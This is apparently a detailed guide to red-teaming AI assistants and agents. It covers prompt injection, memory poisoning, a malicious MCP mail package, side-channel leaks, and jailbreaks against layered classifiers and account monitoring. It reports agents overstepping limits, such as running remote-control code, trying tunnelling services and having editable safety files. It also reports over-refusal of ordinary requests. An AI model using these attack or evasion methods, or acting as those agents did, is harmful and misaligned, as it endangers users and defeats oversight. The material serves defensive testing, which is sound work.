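An assistant that opens links is harder to restrict, because nobody can list in advance every page that users will want. Its developer could allow only complete addresses that appear in the user's request or in a message, since an address composed by the model might contain private data. A small amount of data could still leak. If a hostile message offers eight links and tells the assistant which one to open for each possible answer, the choice reveals three bits.

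The remaining failure was leaving secrets in plain text where the agent could read them. Developers commonly put keys in environment variables, settings that a running program can read. That is reasonable when only the developer's own code runs there, but an agent with a command line can print the keys. The testers also found credentials in code repositories and command histories. Even when network limits stopped the testers from sending secrets out directly, they could often get the agent to display them in the chat.

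Developers can protect keys by keeping them in a separate secrets manager, which gives a short-lived key with narrow permissions only to the process that needs it. In the email assistant, ordinary software can attach the mailbox token to each call so that the token never enters the model's context. Testers can put fake keys wherever real ones might be, then search the answers, logs and outgoing traffic for them.

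### Why instructions in a prompt don't replace these controls

The fix NVIDIA saw most often was a system instruction telling the model to avoid dangerous actions, sometimes with a second model to judge its inputs or outputs. The testers had three general ways around these defences. First, they claimed to be administrators or to be debugging. One agent then wrote and ran a program that gave them remote control of its machine. Second, they led agents gradually through a series of errors until revealing a secret looked like the way to fix the problem. Third, they requested routine actions with hostile side effects, such as installing a package that ran their code. A judging model tends to approve such a request because coding agents often install packages.

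An instruction can make the model less likely to attempt an action, but the action can still succeed unless permissions block it. Suppose a rule in the prompt stops the email assistant from forwarding private mail in 99% of attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 messages has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. If the mail server blocks the assistant's messages to anyone outside the company, further attempts make no difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, including any private information in that input.

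Software controls can also fail, as the list of approved sites did in EchoLeak, but a developer can usually reproduce the fault and fix it. Instructions still help reduce accidental mistakes and guide decisions that can't be written as permissions. For example, a mail server can check whether a colleague is an allowed recipient, but it can't easily check whether a reply reveals too much to them. NVIDIA also recommends using recent models, particularly as judges, but puts this last in its rough order of importance. One of the sandboxes it suggests is its own product, OpenShell, though the same advice applies to competing products.

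### Attacks that stay in memory

Some agents save notes between conversations, such as a user's preferences, or read a file of standing instructions whenever they start. An attacker who can write to these notes or files may need to succeed only once. NVIDIA's testers had agents use their file-editing tools to change the agents' own memory and instruction files. The changes let the testers pose as authorised users or as people doing debugging. In April 2026, NVIDIA also described a vulnerability in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that involved indirect injection through an instruction file called AGENTS.md.

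If an email assistant remembers preferences, a tester can send an email asking it to remember a new address for invoices. After the assistant summarizes it, the tester deletes the email, starts a new session and asks where to send an invoice. If the assistant gives the planted address, deleting the email did not end the attack.

The developer can require the user to confirm each new memory on a screen that the model doesn't control and make instruction files read-only for the agent's account. Recording where each memory came from would also help staff find and remove all the memories that a hostile message created.

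### Tool servers from outside suppliers

Many agents get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. A program called an MCP server provides the tools and runs them when a model calls them. Many products can use the same server, so a malicious change to it can affect all of them.

In September 2025, somebody published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. It impersonated the email company Postmark, which says it had not published an MCP server there. Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, reports that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the attacker controlled.

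In this attack, the model could call the tool with the right recipient and text, and the tool would add another recipient. The attack needed no prompt injection or model error, and a log of the model's calls would have looked normal. Allowing connections only to the mail service might not have helped either, because the copy could leave with the real message. Testers therefore need to compare the model's tool calls with what the mail server sent.

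Koi guesses that the attacker received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, assuming that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads represented organisations actively using it and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi, which sells protection against malicious packages, also describes the tool as part of developers' daily work. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, developers had only two days to come to trust the package before the malicious version appeared.

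After Koi contacted the publisher, he removed the package from npm, but copies already installed were unaffected. A developer can reduce the risk by finding tools through the real supplier's documentation, pinning the version and reviewing each update before installing it. Testers of the email assistant could replace its mail tool in the sandbox with a copy that adds a test recipient, then see whether any safeguard or staff member detects the change.

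### A consumer assistant attacked through its chat window

An article published on Mondaq in July 2026 describes a test in which several of these failures occurred together. ZwillGen's testers attacked an unnamed assistant for everyday personal, business and household tasks, starting with only the chat window available to every customer. By their account, they gained lasting root access, the highest level of control, to the cloud container where the assistant ran. They also removed its safety instructions and used it to plan further attacks.

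The main cause was that the assistant could run commands and little outside the model limited what those commands did. When it couldn't reach the outside network by one route, it tried several tunnelling services, and the testers eventually obtained a remote terminal. Its safety instructions were in ordinary text files that its own account could edit. The developer had configured it to be autonomous and resourceful, so it solved many technical problems that the testers would otherwise have had to solve.

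The assistant wrote a detailed plan for attacking its surroundings, but the testers did not carry it out. They also had it write an email with hidden instructions intended to take over another agent. They call this a proof of concept for an attack that spreads between users, but they report no successful spread, and the article doesn't establish that they reached or harmed another customer.

This is the testers' own account, and outsiders can't check it because the product is unnamed. ZwillGen's page, which the firm revised on 28 August, no longer includes the root compromise. That is a reason not to rely heavily on the details, though it doesn't show that the original account was wrong. The case is still a useful guide to what to test. Root access to an empty, disposable container may matter little, so testers who get it should find out which data, accounts and other machines the container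 can reach. According to Mondaq, agents' cloud accounts usually have more permissions than they need, which can let an attacker with limited access take control of the host machine.

### An outdated video component

Bullwinkel and colleagues found an ordinary software flaw in a generative AI application that processed video using an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for converting audio and video. The testers scanned the services behind the application, uploaded a specially made file, and checked the replies for details of internal resources.

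The flaw was server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to make a network request on their behalf. This is dangerous because the server may be able to reach internal services that the outsider can't, and those services may treat its requests as trusted. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. Isolation still helps after the update because someone may find another flaw in the new version.

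For the email assistant, testers should list every program that opens attachments or images and check its version against public records of vulnerabilities. They should also test the link tool for request forgery by asking it to open a harmless internal page that the user has no permission to see. Lan and colleagues compare the attack on their agent to this older flaw, but their attacker influences a model through ordinary language instead of controlling the request directly.

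### Reading encrypted replies by their length

Many chat products send each token to the user as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text but not the size of each message, which someone on the same Wi-Fi network or at an internet provider may be able to observe. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, used these sizes to guess what the replies said. In the services they attacked, each message contained the whole reply so far. The length of the newest token was therefore

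tᵢ = |mᵢ| − |mᵢ₋₁|

where |mᵢ| is the size of message i.

Many sentences share the same sequence of token lengths. Even if an eavesdropper knew a whole sentence except for one four-letter noun and one five-letter noun, there would be at least 795,600 ways to complete it. Weiss and colleagues therefore trained one language model to reconstruct the opening of a reply from its token lengths, and another to reconstruct the rest, using each guess as context for the next. Training on GPT-4's replies helped because assistants often begin with stock phrases.

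On 10,000 test replies, the method identified the topic of the opening segment, roughly the first sentence, 54.5% of the time and reconstructed that segment very closely 28.9% of the time. For complete replies, the rates were 38% and 5.5%. The paper's abstract gives the higher figures as if they applied to whole responses, and later work, including *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), has repeated similar figures.

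The test for whether a reconstruction had found the topic was also generous, requiring only a score above 0.5 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. One reconstruction that counted as a success turned a sentence about foods that help with mental focus and productivity into one about foods that help with weight loss and inflammation. The results still show a real leak, but an eavesdropper who relied on a reconstruction could easily be wrong about what the user discussed.

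The leak did not depend on any flaw in the model, so retraining would not have fixed it. Weiss and colleagues suggest adding random padding to each message, which uses more bandwidth, or sending tokens in groups, which makes replies appear less smoothly. Sending the complete reply at once would hide the individual token lengths, but the user would have to wait for it. Grouping seems to help. In captured traffic, the method found the topic of 17.7% of openings from OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs, compared with up to 53% on another OpenAI service.

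Later attacks also used the timing of messages. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes classifiers trained to recognise questions about whether money laundering is legal. Microsoft projected that if one conversation in 10,000 concerned that topic, an eavesdropper could catch 5–50% of those conversations without any false alarms for many of the models tested. OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI had added protections by the time of publication, and Microsoft judged that random padding on its Azure service had removed the practical risk. However, the technical paper, *Whisper Leak* (2025), describes padding as only a partial defence and notes that better attacks could change this judgement.

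A model supplier's protection against traffic analysis may not extend to a product built on the model, because the product's own server may receive a padded reply and stream it to the user without padding. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common arrangements and found full defences in only one. In tests on medical and legal applications, its attack recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation. The attacker first had to use the same application to collect examples of its traffic, which is easy for a colleague but may be harder for a stranger.

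Testers can record the encrypted traffic of their own account on the email assistant and compare message sizes with the known text of the summaries. If testers can infer token lengths from the sizes, the developer could send each summary in one piece. Summaries are short, so users would not wait long.

### Cutting a three-stage attack

Microsoft's testers got private user data out of a product in three stages. They learned about its internal functions, planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and then ran the script. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't name the product or say how it was repaired, but their description is enough to work out where a safeguard could have stopped the attack.

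At the first stage, the developer could have withheld functions that the product didn't need and tested its filters in more languages. This would have made the attack harder, but developers shouldn't rely on keeping function names secret, because they can also leak through error messages or documentation. At the second stage, the product could have stopped the model from writing scripts while it was handling outside content. That would also have blocked some legitimate work, such as writing a script to analyse a customer's spreadsheet.

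The third stage offered two opportunities to stop the attack. The product could have run the script in an isolated environment and had each function check whether the user had authorised that access to private data. If the script had still obtained the data, blocking unapproved outgoing connections could have kept the data inside the system. Neither measure relies on the model recognising a hostile instruction, so they are probably the best places to start.

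Suppose the developer added a safeguard at each of these four points, and each one failed 20% of the time. If the failures were independent, an attack would get past all four in 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of attempts. They probably wouldn't be independent, because one hostile text might get past both safeguards that depend on the model, and one configuration error might disable the other two. This is another reason to follow Wang and colleagues' advice and test each safeguard separately. For example, testers can ask the developer for the function names, or put a harmless test script directly into the environment that runs code.

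## Testing filters and account controls against a user bent on misuse

Sometimes the attacker owns the mailbox. Someone who wants a fraudulent letter to a pensioner needs only text, so isolating the tools and restricting outgoing connections won't stop them. The email assistant's developer has to recognise harmful requests, replies or customers.

### The usual chain of safeguards

A request can meet up to four safeguards. An input filter checks it before the model processes it. The model may then refuse, as its developer trained it to. If it complies, an output filter checks the reply, sometimes while the model is still writing. Later, software or staff may review the account's history and suspend the account. The filters are usually classifiers, programs that score how likely a text is to be harmful, and many of them are themselves language models.

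McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, state the rule for the two filters formally. Let q be the request, m(q) the model's reply, f_in and f_out the filters' scores, and t_in and t_out the thresholds at which they block. The user receives

m(q), if f_in(q) < t_in and f_out(m(q)) < t_out

and an empty reply otherwise. The model's own refusal is one possible value of m(q), so an attacker has to get a useful answer out of the model as well as keep both scores low. Lowering either threshold blocks more attacks but also more honest requests, so testers should always report how many honest requests the product refused at the same settings.

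Testers should also record which safeguards an attack got past. After a researcher shared supposedly dangerous output from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, the company told SecurityWeek that its critical safeguards are separate from the model, so getting past the model's refusals does not switch them off. Anthropic also said that some of the output had not come from Fable 5. Someone with logs from each layer could settle such a dispute quickly, but outside testers seldom have them.

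### Why the layers must fail on different inputs

Suppose the input filter misses 10% of attacks and so does the output filter. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(input filter misses) × P(output filter misses, given that the input filter missed)

Suppose an input filter and an output filter each catch 90% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through, and the output filter adds cost without stopping any more attacks. If the output filter misses half of what gets past the input filter, 5% get through. A buyer who knows only that each filter catches 90% of attacks therefore can't tell how well the pair will work. Two filters trained on the same examples are likely to miss the same kinds of attack, and an attacker will look for those.

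To find out how much the layers' failures overlap, testers can run the same attacks against each layer alone and then against the whole chain. In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did something similar with a random sample of prompts from human attackers. A model without safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts. Safety training reduced this to 14%, an input filter to 2%, and an output filter on top of that to 0.5%. The output filter therefore stopped about three quarters of what the input filter had let through, which suggests that their failures overlapped only partly. The starting rate was low, probably because the attackers had reworded their questions so much that even an unrestricted model didn't give them what they wanted.

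### The human test of Anthropic's classifiers

The filters in that study are named after a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is permitted and what is forbidden. A model uses the list to generate examples of both, and the classifiers learn from them. The output classifier rescores the reply after every token, so it can stop the reply before it is finished.

Anthropic wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous subject. It reasoned that somebody without scientific training would need many reliable answers to make a weapon and could not check them, so one lucky answer would be much less useful.

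Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively participated. Over two months they spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on what participants reported. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five.

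Many of the best reports exploited the automated grader. It gave points for expected facts, so attackers could score well by getting very long answers or by rewording a question until it was nearly innocent. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have helped a criminal much less than their scores implied.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an ordinary software error. The product sent up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

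The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A revised version, aimed at chemical weapons misuse, used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. At those rates, an email assistant with 100,000 requests a day would have about 44,000 refusals with the prototype and 380 additional refusals with the revised version. In automated tests, the revised version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone, but those tests didn't include human attackers who could adapt to it.

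In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded Claude model in a week-long demonstration. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them passed all eight, one with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Participants had an automatic grader to tell them when they had succeeded, which a real attacker would lack, and Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even with these advantages, nobody passed all eight questions until the last two days, so a developer who had stopped the test on the fifth day would have reported no breaks.

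### The successors, to 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking text so that the input filter missed it. They could also get the model to answer in substitute words that made sense only alongside the question, which the output filter did not see. The fix was an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it.

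Disguises of this kind can make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one such attack and 49% with another. Testers should check whether an answer that gets through is still useful, though the gap between the two scores suggests that a better disguise might reduce answer quality less.

The exchange classifier used a lot of compute, so Anthropic put a lighter check in front of it and sent only suspicious exchanges on to the classifier. In the latest design, the first check is a linear probe, which scores an exchange by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state, using learned weights. The probe adds almost no compute because the model has already produced those numbers. The table compares the four designs. A high-risk weakness is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions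 with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model, and a universal jailbreak got it to answer all eight.

| Design | Attackers' queries | High-risk weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters (the older design) | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
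| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings are large and fairly convincing, but the evidence that the latest design is also the most robust is weaker. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk weakness. If it were as weak as the design before it, 198,000 queries would turn up 1.7 such weaknesses on average, and a test of that size would find one or none nearly half the time. Even if it were as weak as the oldest design, there would be about a 12% chance of a result this good. Both calculations treat queries as independent, which they are not, since one attacker may send thousands of variations on an idea. The payments and questions also changed between tests.

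The refusal figures also need careful reading, because the size of the drop depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 2025 rate of 0.38%. Compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design, the drop is about a third. Both intermediate designs refused slightly less often than the final one.

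The probe seems to help with shared blind spots. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. The researchers chose the weights that worked best on the test data, which makes the result look better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well. Anthropic argues that internal states are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than outputs, but McKenzie and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past monitors of this type. A company that rents its model can't build a probe, because that requires white-box access.

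No attacker in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two designs. But Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find some for the two-classifier version, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced an automated method that it believes was the first to succeed against constitutional classifiers. The only information the method needs from the system is whether an input was blocked. These successes are a reason to read "no universal jailbreak found" as limited to the people, tools and hours involved in the test.

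It also applies only to the subjects that the classifiers cover. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that in UK AISI's tests, getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. The pensioner's letter belongs to the second group, so the developer of the email assistant can't assume that a supplier's well-tested weapons filter will do anything about fraud.

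### A chain that scored 0%, then 71%

McKenzie and colleagues built their own chain around Qwen3-14B, a model with public weights, and used another public model for both filters. They set the thresholds so that the chain refused 15% of harmless requests, which is too many for most products and favoured the defender. Three standard attacks succeeded on 0% of a set of requests whose answers could cause severe harm, where a request counted as broken if any of several attempts worked.

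An attack aimed at the chain then succeeded on 71% of the same requests. An attack that the team had developed on a different chain succeeded on 33%, even though the team could not see which part of the target had blocked an attempt.

Both figures have limits. The 71% is the best of four final versions, which took 507 hours to develop on high-end processors. For the 33%, the team saved time by testing candidates on the target's individual filters before choosing the best, so the attack had slightly more help than its description suggests. The output filters also ran only on complete replies, and McKenzie and colleagues expect their transferred attack to fail against a filter that checks the reply as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does. Even with these limits, the original 0% is not an adequate measure of the chain's security, because it came only from attacks that took no account of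 the chain.

The more successful attack depended on knowing which layer had blocked a request, because an attacker who knows this can work on one layer at a time. Similarly, if each dial on a three-digit lock clicks at the right number, a thief needs at most 30 tries instead of 1,000. When McKenzie and colleagues wrote their paper, the Claude Opus 4 interface showed which component had blocked a request, and GPT-5 users could infer it from indirect signs.

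They advise developers to make all refusals look alike, for example by having the model write the refusal even when a filter blocked the request. They also advise running every check even after an early one has flagged the request, because a quick refusal reveals that it came from an early check. To make transferred attacks harder, they recommend keeping the filters and closely related ones private, and training them on data that outsiders don't have.

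These repairs have drawbacks. Running every check on a request that the product will refuse anyway wastes computing power, and an honest user who gets a uniform refusal can't tell what to change. The developer can at least log the real reason for support staff. Testers of the email assistant could collect a hundred refusals from each layer, remove the labels, and see whether a colleague can sort them by layer using their wording, error code and delay.

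### Long conversations and deployed applications

A user can also build up to a harmful result over several messages. The user of the email assistant might ask for a polite letter from a bank, then for simpler language, then for a more urgent tone, and finally for a line about moving savings to a new account. If a filter checks only the latest message, each request looks like a small edit. The fix is to score the whole conversation, including any actions the assistant has taken, which Wang and colleagues call trajectory monitoring.

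Testers should measure how much of a conversation the filter can process, and check whether it still detects misuse when the early messages fall outside that limit. If the assistant remembers things between sessions, they should also spread the same request over two days. Wang and colleagues warn that such tests are slow because a convincing conversation may take many attempts, and that the number of possible conversations grows quickly once the model can use tools.

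Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* compares single-message and conversational jailbreaks in 17 popular applications. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. The researchers tested the applications by hand, with results as of November 2024. For each of eight harmful goals, they tried six single-message strategies and two conversational ones. They sent five prompts per strategy, five times each, for 25 attempts.

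Every application was vulnerable to at least one attack. For goals such as malware and hateful content, conversations succeeded in 39.5% to 54.6% of attempts, and single messages in 20.7% to 28.3%. Unit 42 concludes that conversations are generally more effective, but the most effective strategy was a single message that wrapped the request in a story, which succeeded in 52.1% to 73.9% of attempts. Old or unsuitable tricks, some of which hardly ever worked, lowered the single-message average. Unit 42 also chose its two conversational strategies because they seemed the strongest, which it acknowledges may bias the comparison. These results suggest that a test should include both conversations and single messages.

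The percentages are too old to describe current products, but the differences in success rate between goals may last longer. Attempts to extract personal data almost never worked. Conversations revealed an application's system instructions in only 0.2% of attempts, although one single-message strategy did so in 9.9%. A product that resists attacks with one goal may be vulnerable to attacks with another, so an overall success rate doesn't help its developer much.

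Under this design, each application received about 1,600 hostile attempts. Unit 42 does not report whether any operator noticed the attempts or suspended an account. That would have been one of the most useful results for a red team testing a whole system.

### Misuse that no single reply reveals

A filter can classify an entire conversation correctly and still flag nothing, because the harmful part of the task happens elsewhere. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studied users who split a task between two models, giving the difficult but harmless parts to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that is less likely to refuse.

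In some of the experiments, a person chose how to divide the task. In others, the weaker model divided it by writing harmless questions for the more capable model and then using the answers. One task was to produce working code with a security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded about 43% of the time, while neither managed more than 3% alone. Claude 3 Opus could work as intended throughout, since it is meant to write sound code for customers. Both models are now old, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

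Filters on the capable model can't fix this without refusing ordinary work. A red team can still measure how much the product adds to what a misuser could already do, by giving testers a freely available model and comparing what they achieve with and without the product. If the email assistant only improves the grammar of a scam letter that a free model has already written, blocking that edit would achieve little.

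Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a different combination, in which Microsoft's red team gave a jailbroken model the aim of a scam and some advice on persuasion, then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. The resulting system could hold a spoken conversation with a victim, but it was a proof of concept and does not show how many people would have fallen for it. The speech software worked as intended, and many of a scammer's sentences would be unobjectionable in another call. The model's supplier could train it to refuse such instructions and could review complete calls, but the speech software's supplier might notice only that one account was making hundreds of similar calls.

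With code, innocent and harmful uses can be almost impossible to separate. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Willison (2026) quotes security specialist Kate Moussouris's account of the jailbreak that led to the directive. Researchers had asked Fable 5 to review code for security problems, and it refused. They then asked it to fix the code, and used a partly manual process to turn the results into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers the ban absurd because fixing security bugs is an essential use of a coding model. Willison notes that Anthropic classified the method as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

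Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes the new classifier that the company added when it brought the model back. Anthropic reports that government testers found the safeguards extremely strong, but it acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The people affected include programmers who fix vulnerabilities.

### Watching accounts instead of messages

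A pattern of messages may reveal misuse even when no single message does. Wang and colleagues suggest looking for people who repeatedly make harmful requests or who get harmful results. If a small share of users makes most of the harmful requests, banning those users prevents much of the harm. The review doesn't have to happen in real time, so the operator can use slower and more expensive methods, including human reviewers. This kind of monitoring is well suited to catching automated jailbreak searches, which are likely to produce many blocked requests.

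It is hard to choose a rule for banning accounts. Suppose the email assistant's filter wrongly flags 0.05% of honest requests, and an honest user makes 20 requests on each of 250 working days a year. That user would get 2.5 false flags a year on average. If the flags are independent, a rule that bans anyone with three flags in a year would ban about 46% of honest users. A rule that requires three flags in one day would ban only about one honest user in 28,000 each year, but an attacker who knew the rule could stop after two blocked attempts and resume the next day.

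False flags on the same account aren't independent either. A bank's fraud investigator who uses the assistant to discuss scam letters might set off the filter every morning. The testers should therefore create some accounts that imitate honest users whose work resembles misuse, and check that these accounts aren't shut down.

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people if abuse is rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 users are committing fraud, and the detector finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag nine fraudsters and about 100 honest users. Automatic bans would lock those 100 people out of a tool they may need for work. Human review would prevent most of those bans, but someone would have to read the users' private conversations. The developer can reduce the intrusion by showing reviewers only the flagged exchanges, recording who looks at them,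 and deleting them after a fixed time. It can also limit an account's features during the review and let the user appeal.

A banned user may open another account. Wang and colleagues recommend research into detecting when several accounts belong to one person, and into reliable proof of identity. Both would make bans more effective, but they would mean collecting more information about all other users.

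Wang and colleagues want red teams to attack the monitoring too, by trying to complete a harmful task without being noticed. For the email assistant, one test account could ask openly for fraudulent letters, another could make one disguised request a day, and a group of five could share the work. The testers would count how many harmful letters each obtained before anyone intervened, and how long a suspended tester needed to return. The count matters because a suspension after the five-hundredth letter is still recorded as "detected", but it protects far fewer pensioners than a suspension after the first.

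Monitoring also lets staff find a new jailbreak while few people know about it and block it before it spreads. With constitutional classifiers, the developer can add a category to the constitution and generate new training examples. A hasty repair may block too much and need further work. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August cut the number of biology-related requests that the system diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. Many of the diverted requests had been everyday questions, such as what a lab result meant.

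All this depends on the operator running the model. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately can leave out both filters and the probe, and can fine-tune away the refusals. The developer then has no account to suspend, no log to review, and no way to force an update onto the copy. Davies reports that models with public weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A developer can still add filters and account controls to a public model that it hosts, but a test of that product covers only the people who use the hosted version. If the email assistant runs on public weights, a fraudster whose account is suspended can keep using the same model at home, but without the assistant's access to the mailbox.

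## Choosing testers and measuring the results

The developer of the email assistant could hire specialists to attack it, offer prizes to the public, or run a program that writes hostile messages all night. These methods find different faults and differ in cost. Their success rates often can't be compared, because one may be calculated per attempt and another per test case.

### Experts, competitions and automated attackers

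Security experts are most useful when an attack has to combine several faults, as EchoLeak did. Experts in other fields can judge harm. For example, a fraud investigator can say whether a letter would deceive a pensioner. But experts are expensive, they tend to start with methods they already know, and a few of them won't produce a meaningful attack success rate. If two experts find six flaws in a fortnight, the developer learns only that the product has at least six flaws.

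Competitions bring in more people with more varied ideas. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company that tests models for several large AI developers, opened a public platform called the Arena in September 2024. At the time, most contestants tried to talk chatbots into breaking their rules. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that contestants broke some models within minutes, and that clever contestants could usually break even the best-defended ones within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. The community grew to about 15,000 people, judging by its chat channel.

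Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with an indirect prompt injection contest. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, and new scenarios were scheduled each week until 2 November. These attacks take more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to make them. An agent that survives such a contest may therefore have faced fewer capable attackers than the size of the community suggests.

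A competition needs a target that strangers can attack safely. The Arena uses simulated environments, which Gray Swan monitors for signs that an agent is escaping. The Arena's rules require a person to direct each agent and bar anyone who ignores an agent's misbehavior. The developer of the email assistant would likewise have to give contestants a sandboxed copy, with the limits described earlier.

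Prizes also affect what contestants look for. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al.) describes a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, in which shorter hostile texts scored more points. A real attacker would care less about length than about whether the user notices anything.

Automated attackers can make thousands of attempts and repeat the same test after every change to the product, but they are less inventive than human testers. Nasr and colleagues used a search program that tried encodings, foreign languages and fake system messages, but they noticed no completely new strategy among its attacks.

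In the same study, people and the search program attacked 29 of the same scenarios, which allows a rare direct comparison. In every scenario at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program, so the crowd's advantage came partly from its size. The program ran only once on each scenario, and several independent runs might have narrowed the gap.

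For most products, it makes sense to run an automated attacker first and again after each change, and to save the experts for finding combinations of faults and judging harm. A competition is worth the expense when a product has resisted both the automated attacker and the experts, and many people will depend on it.

### How an automated attacker works

Most automated attackers repeatedly propose a hostile text, try it, score the result and revise the text. Suppose the goal is to get the email assistant to send an invented account number to an outside address. The program writes a message, puts it in a test mailbox and asks the assistant for a summary. If the number doesn't arrive, the program uses the assistant's answer and tool calls to write a better message. It then resets the mailbox and tries again, until it succeeds or uses up its budget.

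Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, write the loop as follows, where q is the task, xₖ the hostile text at attempt k, τₖ the record of what the agent did, and yₖ equals 1 for a success:

τₖ = Exec(q, xₖ), yₖ = Judge(q, τₖ)

and, if yₖ = 0,

cₖ = Critic(τₖ), xₖ₊₁ = Proposer(xₖ, cₖ)

A critic explains why an attempt failed, and a proposer writes the next one. A yes-or-no result doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, so many attackers also use a graded score. Nasr and colleagues had a separate model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. Their search program kept a pool of promising texts and had a model produce variations on them. Another version used reinforcement learning, so the scores also changed the attacking model's weights.

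Kang and colleagues tested which session should criticise an attack attempt and which should propose the next one. When a separate session of the model did both, attacks succeeded in 57.3% of tasks. When the attacked agent explained its own failure and a separate session wrote the next attempt, the rate rose to 63.2%. The agent's session still contained the details of the attempt, including any reasoning available to it, and removing that reasoning lowered success by 6 to 17 percentage points. Testers who can read the email assistant's internal records should therefore use them, but should report that an outsider would not have them.

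When the attacked agent also had to write the next attack, the success rate fell to 46.2%. The agent refused to write one in 47.8% of tasks, compared with 13.9% in the better arrangement. Refusals explain only part of the drop, because one agent rarely refused but still wrote much weaker attacks. Since a low success rate can mean that the attacking model refused or wrote weak attacks, testers should read a sample of its attempts before attributing the result to the product's defenses.

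### What PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo test

Three widely used open-source tools automate parts of this work. **garak**, a scanner from NVIDIA, sends a model a catalogue of known attacks and runs detectors on the replies. It is suitable for a first check or for comparing a supplier's old and new models, but its standard attacks are not tailored to a particular company's mailboxes or approval rules.

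**PyRIT** is a Microsoft toolkit for testers who can program. They choose a target, a set of prompts, ways of altering those prompts (such as translating them or putting them in an image), an attack strategy and a scorer. It can run conversations of several messages, and testers can connect it to a complete product by writing their own integration.

With Promptfoo, the developer describes what the product is for and connects its interface, and the tool generates test cases to match. It can rerun them whenever the code changes, so it suits developers who want to catch old faults that return.

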